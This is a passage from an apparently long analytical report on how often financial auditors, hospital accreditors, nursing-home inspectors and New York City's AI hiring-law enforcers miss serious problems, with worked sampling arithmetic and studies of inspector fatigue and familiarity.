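The same calculation for restatements implies that 41% of large companies were misreporting in an average year. The study's conclusion calls this misreporting material, but its results section does not call all of it severe, because the data include inconsequential cases. It is therefore safer to read the 41% as covering all misreporting, not only material misreporting.

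Other researchers' estimates are mostly higher than 10%. Dichev and colleagues (2013) surveyed 169 finance chiefs and estimated from their answers that 18% of companies managed their earnings to misrepresent performance. Zakolyukina (2018) used a statistical model of executives' incentives and estimated that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is discovered. The studies define the problem so differently that their estimates mainly show how strongly prevalence depends on the definition.

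In these figures, "caught" means caught by anyone, including employees, journalists and regulators, so auditors themselves must have caught a smaller share. In an average year, an estimated 10% of large companies were committing fraud, and about 1% were committing frauds that auditors helped to expose, so auditors helped to expose roughly one fraud in ten. This share is somewhat unfair to auditors, because 35% of an earlier set of these lawsuits concerned a failure to disclose some other offence, as at Sotheby's, which an audit of the accounts would not normally find. Leaving out such cases would raise the auditors' share to about 15%.

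The detection data are more than 20 years old. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and tightened the rules for auditors and executives. The study cannot show whether the law improved detection.

### Control weaknesses that went unreported

The same law requires public companies to report whether their internal accounting controls work, and at many companies the auditor must also give an opinion on them. A "material weakness" is a flaw in the controls serious enough to let a material error through. The report is meant to warn investors before an error becomes public.

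*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that had restated their accounts and that, in hindsight, had weak controls at the time of the original error. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports they issued alongside the incorrect accounts, and that share fell over time. The rest had reported that their controls were effective.

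Rice, Weber and Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004, when the reporting duty began, and the end of 2010. Global Compliance News reports that 134 of them, or 20%, had disclosed material weaknesses before announcing the restatement.

Unlike the Andersen study, this research starts with known problems, so it comes closer to measuring the miss rate directly. But it measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what their auditors noticed. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to disclose weaknesses, which suggests that some withheld them deliberately. The sample also includes only weaknesses that led to a restatement. If an auditor finds a weakness early and gets the company to fix it before it causes an error, the company never enters the sample. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their result may not hold for weaknesses that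 did not lead to a restatement.

### Companies that failed without a warning

Auditors also have to judge whether a company can stay in business. If there is serious doubt, they must add a "going-concern" warning to their opinion. Bankruptcy is easy to observe, so researchers can check whether bankrupt companies had received the warning.

In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman identified 572 Dutch organisations that had been legally required to have audits before going bankrupt between 2012 and 2020. Only 62 of their audit opinions for the last year before bankruptcy were publicly available, and 39 of those (63%) contained no going-concern warning.

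The missing opinions could easily change this result. Most of the organisations filed no accounts for their final year, and some of their auditors may have withheld an opinion because they doubted the company would survive. The fashion company Mexx went bankrupt in March 2015. Its auditor, Deloitte, had privately warned management about the danger in June 2014, but Mexx filed only unaudited accounts that year, so its creditors never saw the warning. Bosman also points out that a company's prospects can collapse after the auditor signs, in which case even a perfect audit would have given no warning.

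Bosman's data also show how much the choice of denominator matters. The paper describes both 63% and 0.03% as the rate of missed warnings, and both figures count the same 39 cases. Of the available audit opinions on organisations that soon failed, 63% contained no warning, so this figure is a miss rate. The 0.03% is the share of those cases among the 137,838 Dutch audit opinions known to contain no warning. It measures remaining risk, and is small mainly because bankruptcy is rare among audited organisations. Both figures are correct, so the same data can be used to defend auditors or to criticise them.

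The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured as a share of warnings or of surviving organisations. Dutch auditors issued 2,716 going-concern warnings for the years 2012 to 2018, and 2,503 of them (92%) were not followed by bankruptcy within three years of the balance sheet date. Those 2,503 warnings went to only about 2% of the organisations that survived. Many were probably justified, since a warning means the auditor has serious doubt about survival, not that the auditor predicts failure, and some companies find new money in time.

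The Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield found an even higher miss rate among larger companies. It examined the 250 largest listed companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, and three quarters of the audit reports from the year before the collapse had no going-concern warning. According to ICAEW, the Lab found that KPMG had warned in 38% of its cases, Deloitte in 36%, PwC in 23%, EY in 20% and auditors outside the Big Four in 17%. ICAEW objects that the Lab said too little about the government's failure to reform auditing and directors' role in corporate failures. That is a fair point about blame for the collapses, but it does not change the number of missing warnings.

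More recent Dutch evidence is encouraging. The AFM, the Dutch audit regulator, reports in its *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025) that auditors have been giving more going-concern warnings about clients that later went bankrupt. But more warnings do not always mean better audits. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia matched audits to PCAOB inspection results and found that those with going-concern warnings were more likely to be deficient. Aobdia suggests that auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer.

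### Who finds fraud first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members every two years about frauds they have investigated. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips, mostly from employees, exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal auditors found 15% and management reviews found 13%. External auditors were the first to find no more than 3%, although 83% of the victim organisations had their accounts externally audited.

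Most of these frauds were too small for an auditor to be looking for them, though people often cite this figure as evidence that audits are nearly useless against fraud. The median loss was $104,000, far below the materiality threshold of a large company. Only 6% of cases involved falsified accounts, the kind of fraud that auditors are most directly responsible for finding. The frauds that external auditors did find were larger than usual, with a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for frauds discovered through tips.

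The survey also includes only discovered frauds, so external auditors' 3% is a share of detected fraud, not of all fraud. If an employee reports a theft in March, the survey does not count it for the auditor, even if the auditor would have found it at the end of the year. The figure shows that organisations rarely learn of fraud from their external auditor, but not how many frauds the auditor would have missed.

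### Errors that auditors correct before publication

All of these measures count problems in published accounts, failed companies or frauds that ran long enough to be investigated. They leave out the errors that auditors catch before publication, which is a large part of what auditors do. When an auditor finds a material error in draft accounts, the company usually corrects it and the auditor gives a clean opinion on the corrected version, so outsiders cannot tell that there was ever a problem.

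Suppose 100 companies each prepare draft accounts with a material error. Their auditors find 80 of the errors, and the companies correct them. The other 20 companies publish wrong accounts with clean audit opinions, and six of them later restate. A researcher who studies only the six restatements will find a miss rate of 100%, although the auditors missed 20% of the errors.

The Andersen study has the same limitation, because it estimates only the fraud that remained in companies' public statements after they were audited. It finds that two thirds of that fraud stays hidden, but auditors could have stopped much more before publication. Audits may also prevent some misconduct, since managers have less reason to falsify a figure if they expect an auditor to check it.

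It is hard to establish from public data how many errors auditors correct. US auditors have to tell each client's audit committee which errors the company corrected and which it did not. If regulators collected these figures and published the totals, researchers could include the corrected errors when calculating the share of errors that auditors miss. The studies published so far show that auditors miss most of the serious problems that later come to light, but not what share of all serious problems they miss.

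The rates in this table therefore have very different denominators, and a reader should check the last column before comparing any two of them.

| Measure | Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements after inspection, 2025 | 0.3% | 1 audit that led to a restatement | 312 inspected audits at six US firms |
| Major restatements after inspection, 2009–2022 | 0.8% | 37 audits that led to a "Big R" restatement | 4,668 inspected audits at US firms inspected every year |
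| Detection of misconduct by anyone | at most 33% | restatements and auditor-exposed frauds that normally come to light | all such misconduct at large US companies, begun before December 2001 |
| Prevalence of alleged securities fraud | about 10% | companies committing it in an average year, detected or not | all large US public companies, 1998–2005 |
| Control weaknesses disclosed in time | 32.4% | companies that reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong | restating US companies that had weak controls (study published in 2012) |
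| Missing going-concern warnings, Netherlands | 63% | 39 opinions without a warning | 62 available opinions for the year before bankruptcy, 2012–2020 |
| Bankruptcy after an opinion without a warning, Netherlands | 0.03% | the same 39 opinions | 137,838 opinions known to contain no warning, 2012–2020 |
| Missing going-concern warnings, large listed companies | about 75% | audit reports without a warning | audit reports from the year before collapse at the 250 largest failures, 2010–2022 |
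| Frauds first found by external auditors | at most 3% | frauds that external auditors were the first to detect | 2,402 detected frauds, investigated 2024–2025 |

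## What second inspections reveal in other fields

Financial regulators read parts of an auditor's file but do not repeat the audit. In some other fields, a second inspector examines the same building or documents soon after the first. Comparing their findings measures missed problems more directly, because nobody has to wait for a scandal or a bankruptcy to expose them.

### Estimating what both inspectors missed

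Suppose two inspectors search the same factory separately. The first finds 20 problems, the second finds 15, and 10 problems appear on both lists, so together they have found 25. We can estimate how many problems neither has found by using the second list to test the first inspector, who found 10 of the 15 problems on it, or two thirds. If the first inspector also found two thirds of all the problems in the factory, then 20 is two thirds of the total, so the factory has about 30 problems, about five of which neither inspector found.

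In general, if the inspectors find n₁ and n₂ problems and share m of them, the total number of problems N is roughly:

N ≈ n₁·n₂ / m

Here m is the number of problems both inspectors found, not the miss rate. The formula equates two estimates of the first inspector's success rate: n₁/N, the share of all problems that the first inspector found, and m/n₂, the share of the second inspector's problems that the first also found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many marked ones are in the next catch.

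The first inspector's miss rate is 1 − m/n₂, or one third in this example. Calculating it requires only the second inspector's list and the overlap, which may be all a programme publishes.

The method assumes that the second inspector is no more likely to find a problem the first one found than any other problem. In practice, some problems are easier for everyone to find. For example, two inspectors might each find 80% of 50 easy problems and 20% of 50 hard ones. Each would find 50 problems, and on average they would share 34, mostly easy ones. The formula would give a total of about 74 problems and a miss rate of 32% for each inspector, when the true figures are 100 and 50%.

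Problems that neither inspector can find have no effect on the estimate. If the factory in the first example also had 20 hazards behind a locked door, both lists would stay the same and the formula would still give 30 problems instead of 50. Shared blind spots therefore make both the estimated total and the estimated miss rate too low.

Other errors make the first inspector's miss rate look higher than it was. A new problem may appear between the visits, or the second inspector may report something that isn't a problem. Repairs can distort the result even more. If the factory fixes all 20 problems on the first list before the second inspector arrives, only problems the first inspector missed are left to find, and the apparent miss rate is 100%. Restatements are a flawed measure of auditors for the same reason.

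### Hospitals that accreditors had already inspected

US hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions to take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. State inspectors can check whether they do, but most hospitals choose a private accreditor, which typically charges them a fee. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, used to test the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of the same hospitals.

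CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes the method. State inspectors did a full inspection within 60 days of the accreditor's, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then checked whether the accreditor had reported anything comparable to each serious deficiency the state found, even at a lower severity. If even one had no match, CMS counted the whole inspection as "disparate". The disparity rate is the share of inspections in the sample that were disparate.

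CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) defines a serious deficiency as one that substantially limits a facility's capacity to give adequate care or adversely affects patients' health and safety. A deficiency can meet this definition before any patient has been harmed.

The last full year of results is fiscal year 2019. The first four columns of figures below are from CMS, and the last is the third divided by the second.

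| Type of facility | Inspected twice | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed at least one, where the state found any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
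| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |

Where state inspectors found a serious deficiency, accreditors missed at least one in 88% of cases, for both hospitals and home health agencies. The disparity rate is far lower for home health agencies because few of them had a serious deficiency to miss. CMS attributes this mainly to there being no building to inspect, since these agencies treat patients at home. In the terms used earlier, the disparity rate is closest to the share of *all* cases that contain a missed problem, so it depends on prevalence as well as on the miss rate.

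The 88% overstates how often accreditors miss any particular problem, because catching only some of a hospital's serious deficiencies still counts as a miss. At a hospital with two serious deficiencies, an accreditor with a 50% chance of catching each would miss at least one 75% of the time.

CMS also counts the deficiencies individually. By that count, hospital accreditors missed 72 of 129, or 56%, but the two numbers seem to use different units. The 129 includes 53 citations for the physical environment (the building and its fire safety), but only 48 hospitals had a serious deficiency of any kind, so some hospitals must be counted more than once. The 72 includes 24 misses in this category, apparently counting each hospital once, because 24 is also the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed such a deficiency. CMS reports that 31 hospitals had a serious physical-environment deficiency.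 Using 31 instead of 53 gives 72 misses out of 107, or about two thirds.

Accreditors do better when compared on specific fire-safety faults. In fiscal years 2019 and 2020, state inspectors cited hospitals 158 times for problems with fire and smoke barriers, and accreditors missed 60 of these, or 38%. CMS reports a disparity rate of 6.25% because it divides the 60 misses by all 960 fire-safety citations. Someone who read 6.25% as the miss rate for these barriers would understate it by a factor of about six.

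### How far to trust the hospital figures

This comparison treats the state inspectors' list as correct, but the list could include false deficiencies or omit real ones. If a fifth of the 107 deficiencies were state mistakes that the accreditors rightly left out, the accreditors would still have missed 51 of the remaining 86, or 59%. False deficiencies would have to be very common to explain most of the disagreement.

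The gap between visits is harder to account for. CMS assumes that a serious deficiency the state found was already there when the accreditor visited, but acknowledges that conditions may have changed in the gap of up to 60 days. A missing sprinkler was probably missing all along, but a lapse in infection control might be new. Hospitals also had time to fix problems the accreditor had told them about, and the comparison would leave out any they fixed before the state arrived, even though the accreditor had caught them.

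However, the data don't include problems that both inspectors missed. The disparity rate also excludes serious problems that the accreditor found and the state missed, so it can't show which inspector was better or provide the numbers needed to estimate how many problems existed in total. Two thirds is a reasonable estimate of how often accreditors failed to report what state inspectors found soon afterwards, but the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

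Chance affects the hospital figure less than those for the smaller groups. The 42% disparity rate for the 99 hospitals has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, while the 88% rate for home health is based on only eight agencies. The rate was also high before 2019. CMS considers disparity rates to have been unacceptably high for most types of facility since fiscal year 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 2004 that CMS change how it measures the rate for hospitals.

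CMS suspended the second inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Its 2026 rule replaces them with direct observation, in which state inspectors accompany the accreditor and evaluate its work. ASHE, an association for hospital engineers, reports that the change is meant to reduce the burden on providers. According to a CMS (2026) memo, a "process disparity rate" will replace the old rate.

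Observation could show why accreditors miss things, which comparing two separate lists cannot. But accreditors may be more careful when someone is watching, and the observer may overlook the same faults they do. The new rate will be closer to the deficiency rate in financial auditing, because it will measure how well the accreditor worked. The United States will lose one of its few regular measures of how often an assessor misses serious problems.

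### Nursing homes and the inspectors who check them

State inspectors examine nursing homes under contract with CMS, and federal teams check their work in two ways, according to GAO. In a comparative survey, the federal team inspects the home again independently. In an observational survey, it watches the state team at work. Only comparative surveys can produce a miss rate. By law, the federal team must carry out these checks within two months of the state's inspection.

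In fiscal years 2002 to 2007, state inspectors missed at least one serious deficiency in 15% of the nursing home inspections that federal officials checked, according to McKnight's, a trade publication reporting GAO's findings. In nine states the figure was above 25%. The missed problems included malnutrition, bedsores and abuse.

Less serious problems were much easier to miss, or at least much more common. The 2010 update to GAO's *Nursing Homes* reports found that about 70% of comparative surveys in fiscal years 2002 to 2008 identified at least one lower-level deficiency that the state had missed. So the same inspectors, in much the same period, had a miss rate of either 15% or 70%, depending on how serious a problem had to be to count.

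Like the hospital disparity rate, the 15% is a share of all the inspections checked, not a miss rate. If federal teams had found serious deficiencies in 30% of the homes, state inspectors would have missed at least one serious deficiency in half of those homes. The lower figure for nursing homes therefore doesn't prove that state inspectors are more careful than private accreditors.

The nursing home and hospital results are also hard to compare because they treat severity differently. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009) defines "understatement" as either failing to cite a serious deficiency or citing it at too low a level. An inspector who notices a resident's bedsores but records them as a minor problem has therefore understated them. In the hospital programme, an accreditor would have received full credit for doing the equivalent, so some of the accreditors' matches may be cases that GAO would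 have counted as understatement.

Fewer reported problems can also mean worse inspection. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) looked at five large states where the number of reported serious deficiencies had fallen significantly. In 8% to 33% of their comparative surveys there, federal teams found serious deficiencies that state inspectors had missed, so at least part of the apparent improvement may have been a decline in detection. GAO also found that inspectors reported serious deficiencies in about 6% of homes in one state and about 54% in another. Care probably varies between states, but it is unlikely to vary that much.

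These results matter for the hospital figures too, because state agencies carry out the second hospital inspections. If their hospital teams also overlook serious problems, the figures leave out any that both the accreditor and the state missed.

### Factories and food plants

Disasters exposed the best-known failures of factory and food-safety audits. In July 2011, a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon producer, a score of 96%. Within weeks, people were falling ill from *Listeria* bacteria on its melons, and 33 of them died. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. A fire there the next month killed more than 250 people.

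These cases show that a good score can be badly wrong, but they do not give a miss rate. Nobody knows how many other plants had the same faults and good scores but no outbreak or fire. Investigators also arrive after a disaster knowing what went wrong, which makes the fault look more obvious than it may have been to the auditor. Re-testing a random sample of sites avoids both problems. Researchers did this in Gujarat, India, when they measured factory pollution again after private audits.

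### New York City's law on hiring software

The most relevant comparison for AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, an independent auditor must calculate and compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of this "bias audit" and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

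The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential issues, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

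If all 17 potential issues are real and include the one the department found, the department missed 16 of them, or 94%. The Comptroller has not established them as violations, however. Even if only four were real, including the one the department found, it would still have missed three quarters of them. One company could account for several issues, so the figures do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

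The disagreement probably comes more from differences in method than in judgement. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its own formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, see the difference as a sign of gaps in the department's review criteria and in how much of the law its reviews covered.

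The Comptroller's staff also tested how the city handled complaints by calling its 311 hotline with concerns about hiring tools. They found that 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had received very few complaints, which might otherwise have suggested that employers were obeying the law. Because the staff knew how many calls they had made, the test gives a true miss rate for the complaints system, although only for the kinds of calls they tried.

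None of these figures measures how often bias auditors miss biased software. The department checked whether employers had met their legal duties, and the Comptroller reviewed that work. To test the auditors, someone would need to examine the hiring tools again with the same data.

Even the number of employers that should have published an audit is unknown. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) searched for every public bias audit from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 116. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its software.

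### Which rates can be compared with financial audits

The three programmes differ in almost everything that affects the result:

| | Hospitals | Nursing homes | New York hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | private accreditor | state inspectors | city department |
| Second check | state inspectors | federal inspectors | State Comptroller |
| Time between checks | up to 60 days | up to two months | varied, within an audit of two years' work |
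| What counted as a miss | serious deficiency with no comparable finding at any level | serious deficiency the state did not cite | potential breach the city did not identify |
| Result | 42 of 99 inspections (2019) | 15% of inspections checked (2002–2007) | at least 17 potential issues, against the city's one |

For the large US firms, 0.8% of inspected audits between 2009 and 2022 led to a major restatement. This is the closest financial equivalent of the 42% and the 15%, which are also shares of checked cases in which a second inspection found a serious problem that the first had missed. But hospital inspectors walked through the building, while the PCAOB's inspectors only read parts of the auditor's file. A company also has to accept that its accounts were wrong before it restates them, whereas a state inspector can cite a hospital that disagrees. These differences alone could explain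 much of the difference between 0.8% and 42%.

The estimate that accreditors missed two thirds of serious deficiencies is more comparable to Rice and Weber's finding that about two thirds of companies with weak controls had not disclosed the weaknesses. Both measure the share of known problems missing from the first report, but the samples are so different that the similarity between the figures is partly coincidence.

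Hospital inspections also differ from financial audits because a dishonest company may forge documents to mislead its auditor, while a faulty smoke barrier is visible to any inspector. The hospital results are therefore evidence that assessors can miss many serious problems even when nobody is trying to hide them, but they do not show how much worse assessors would do when someone is. To produce a comparable figure for financial audits, a second firm would have to repeat a random sample of audits with the same access to the companies.

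## Why auditors miss problems they were hired to find

Assessors miss problems for reasons other than concealment, as the hospital inspections showed. Payment can bias them, but assessors who want to be right still test too little or see a fault without recognising it.

### How auditors decide how much to test

Auditors plan their work around the "audit risk model", the three-part calculation introduced earlier. PCAOB's *AS 1101* calls the chance of a material error inherent risk, the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it control risk, and the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it detection risk. Their product is the audit risk, the risk of a wrong clean opinion:

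audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling, splits detection risk in two because auditors look for errors both by comparing the company's figures with what they would expect and by checking individual transactions. The standard gives worked figures for an auditor who wants an audit risk of 5% and assumes an inherent risk of 100%. If this auditor thinks the company's controls miss half of material errors and the comparisons miss 30% of those, the chance that an error gets past both is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. The transaction checks can then miss a third of the remaining errors, since a third of 15% is 5%.

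Now suppose the controls actually catch nothing. An error then has a 30% chance of reaching the auditor's checks, which still miss a third of such errors, so the audit risk is 10%, twice what the auditor intended. To bring the risk back to 5%, the checks could miss only a sixth. If a material error would make 5% of the company's invoices wrong, the auditor would need to check 35 invoices, but one who trusts the controls would stop at 22.

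An auditor who trusts the controls more may skip the transaction checks entirely. If she thinks the controls miss only 10% of errors and the comparisons miss 30%, she calculates a risk of 3% before checking a single transaction. That is below the 5% target, so under the standard further testing may be unnecessary. But if the controls actually catch nothing, the risk is 30%.

Deloitte's revenue sample at the consumer goods company was too small because Deloitte had relied on the company's controls without testing any controls over prices. The PCAOB found such overreliance in one of the Deloitte audits it inspected in 2025, two in 2024 and none in 2023.

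The model also makes it easy to treat the stages as independent safeguards, when each probability should be the chance of failure *given that the earlier stages have failed*. A chief executive who can override the controls can probably also make the figures look normal, so in a fraud the controls and the comparisons tend to fail together. If both fail completely in the first example, the audit risk is 33% rather than 5%.

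The PCAOB does not present the model as a complete formula. The calculation also assumes a negligible risk that the auditor will pick an unsuitable procedure or misread the evidence, yet many real failures happen for these reasons.

### What a clean sample can rule out

If a share q of a company's invoices are faulty, a randomly chosen invoice has a 1−q chance of being sound. The chance that n randomly chosen invoices are all sound is therefore:

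(1−q)ⁿ

If 5% of items are faulty, 59 is the smallest random sample with less than a 5% chance of containing no faulty items. An auditor who checks 59 random items and finds no faults can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. The total number of items makes almost no difference unless that total is very small.

Samples of this size are normal. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international firms. The firms' usual settings for testing a control imply samples of 22 to 59 items. The table shows the chance that a sample contains no faulty items.

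| Share of items that are faulty | 22 items | 59 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

A control that fails one time in 20 would pass a 22-item test about a third of the time. Larger samples help slowly, and even 500 items with no faults only lower the upper limit on the fault rate to 0.6%, according to McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*.

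When checking transactions, firms accept much lower confidence if their other evidence looks good. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it accepts 30% confidence when it rates the inherent and control risks as low and its comparisons as effective, but wants 95% when all of these look bad. If 5% of items were faulty, 30% confidence would require checking seven items and 95% would require 59. The firms plan these samples in amounts of money rather than fault rates, so their actual numbers will differ, but an auditor who wrongly trusts the controls can still end up checking very few items.

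Random sampling is far worse at finding a single concealed fault. If one of 10,000 invoices is false, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to check 9,500 invoices for a 95% chance. All six firms require or encourage their auditors to examine every item above the largest error they could tolerate in the account, so one very large false invoice would be examined. But if a fraudster splits the amount across 50 of the 10,000 invoices, each too small to attract attention, a sample of 59 will miss all of them about 74% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to testing AI models for rare behaviour.

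All of this assumes the auditor recognises a faulty invoice in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of the faulty invoices examined, a 5% fault rate is as hard to detect as a 2.5% rate would be for an auditor who spots them all. The chance of finding nothing in 59 invoices rises from 5% to 22%. An auditor who can't recognise the fault will miss it even after checking every invoice.

Auditors can also miss problems by sampling from the wrong list. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm what they owe according to its books. Their answers will not reveal a debt that the company never recorded, however many customers reply.

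Auditors can also find an error and then underestimate it. If they sample 50 of 1,000 similar items and find $3,000 of overstatements, they should assume about $60,000 across the whole set. An expert at one firm told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes skip this step because the error in the sample looks small. Another firm lets teams treat an error as a one-off without consulting anyone outside the team, while a third forbids it.

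### What firms blame

Firms do root-cause analyses of their deficient audits to learn why an auditor trusted a bad control or overlooked a fault, which the arithmetic does not explain. They interview the team and go through its files, time sheets and training records. In 34 of the 52 jurisdictions that IFIAR surveyed, firms report the results to the regulator.

The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), summarises the common causes. Teams relied too heavily on the previous year's work, looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and paid too little attention to areas that seemed routine. Specialists and senior reviewers often joined too late to challenge anything. *Root Cause Analysis* (2024), by PCAOB staff, gives a similar list that also includes unrealistic time budgets, heavy workloads and staff turnover.

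The PCAOB staff describe one firm that had not properly tested how a client's managers reviewed the accounting for a takeover. The audit partner had relied heavily on a senior manager who was new to the team and did not know the company well. Senior team members also did not know how to test this type of review and had not had enough training. Fixing only one of these problems might not have been enough.

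These analyses are useful for deciding what to fix, but they are weak evidence about causes. Firms are explaining their own failures, and they already know how the audit turned out. Almost any audit team can truthfully report that it was short of time. To show that time pressure causes deficiencies, a firm would at least need to find more of it in its bad audits than in its good ones. The PCAOB says some firms make this comparison, but neither regulator reports how often each cause occurs. PCAOB staff also warn that firms using a checklist of causes tend to find the causes on the checklist. Many of the smaller firms, which generally have the highest deficiency rates, do little or no such analysis.

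Firms may also prefer explanations that flatter their leaders. Many blamed the surge in deficiencies in 2021 and 2022 on remote work and on new staff who had missed in-person training. PCAOB staff replied that senior staff and firm leaders are responsible for training and supervising new staff. Remote work may well have made that harder, but the firms' explanation doesn't show by how much.

Better evidence comes from restaurants and factories, where researchers can compare different inspectors' reports on the same site. The three studies below are not experiments, because nobody assigned the inspectors at random. Experiments do support one item on the regulators' lists. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites psychological experiments in which cognitive biases affected financial auditors' work. The points about late specialists, poor planning and weak supervision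 rest mainly on the opinions of regulators and firms.

### Inspectors who come back

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) analysed about 427,000 inspections of Florida restaurants between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported an average of 9.4 violations, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before. The number dropped sharply when the same inspector returned and jumped again when a new one took over.

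Bribery is an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount, so a restaurant had little to gain from bribing an inspector. The pattern also persisted when Jin and Lee corrected statistically for the possibility that the agency sent new inspectors to dirtier restaurants.

Jin and Lee offer two other explanations. The first is that inspectors care about different things. A restaurant that expects the same inspector back will fix whatever that inspector complained about, so a newcomer with other priorities finds the problems that the previous inspector tolerated. The second is that inspectors may search less thoroughly once they think they know a place. After accounting for the differences between inspectors, Jin and Lee found that a newcomer still reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on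 a second visit, and they attribute this gap to attention. If they are right, a returning inspector leaves out roughly one in eight of the violations that a newcomer would report.

Short and colleagues found a smaller effect in 16,795 audits of working conditions that one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. Most of these audits had at least two auditors, so a colleague may have noticed some of what the returning auditor overlooked.

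Returning auditors probably did not go to better factories, because the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and the study compared audits of the same factory. The researchers also allowed for the tendency of violations to fall with each successive audit, which might reflect real improvements.

Neither study shows that financial auditors should avoid clients they know. A large company's accounts are much harder to understand than a restaurant kitchen, and in the takeover case the firm blamed a manager who didn't know the client well enough.

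### Tired inspectors

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel examined thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors reported fewer violations the more of the day they had already spent inspecting. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, the number fell by 3.2% with each successive inspection in a day and was 5.1% lower when a visit risked running past the end of the shift.

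Inspectors also reported more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening hygiene, although one place's hygiene is no evidence about the next kitchen's. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if these carry-over effects were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared.

The shift result is hard to explain unless inspectors are less thorough when they want to go home, since their wanting to leave does not make a kitchen cleaner. The result makes the regulators' concern about audit deadlines more plausible, but it does not show how much deadlines matter in a financial audit, where the work takes months and several people review it.

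### Training, experience and team make-up

At the factories, audit teams with more training in skills such as interpreting labour law and spotting manipulated payrolls reported more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a team member with a postgraduate degree made no detectable difference, so specific skills seem to matter more than general education.

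Teams with longer-serving auditors also found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Short and colleagues had expected the gains to shrink, partly because experienced inspectors may notice a minor violation and decide not to report it.

All-female teams reported 0.35 more violations per audit than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported nearly half a violation more than all-male teams. The difference between mixed and all-female teams could easily be due to chance. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women, who talked more openly to female auditors, while male managers sometimes found it hard to open up to women. That would explain why teams with at least one woman reported more violations, but the study could not test this directly.

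These results count reported violations, which nobody went back to the factories to check. A team that reports more violations could be stricter about trivial faults rather than better at finding serious ones. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only types of violation that auditors were supposed to interpret the same way everywhere.

The measured differences between inspectors, 4% and 18%, are also far too small to explain why hospital accreditors missed around two thirds of serious deficiencies. Such studies compare inspectors with each other, so they cannot detect problems that all of them miss.

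Differences between individual inspectors can be much larger than the average effect of fatigue or familiarity. In Florida, the strictest and most lenient inspectors differed by about 22 violations per visit, even after Jin and Lee accounted for the restaurant and the date and excluded a few outliers. Inspectors cited an average of 7.9 violations per visit. Some of the gap between inspectors is probably noise, but standard training clearly did not make their inspections uniform. They all worked for the same agency, which required at least 120 hours of training in their first year.

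### Evidence that comes from the auditee

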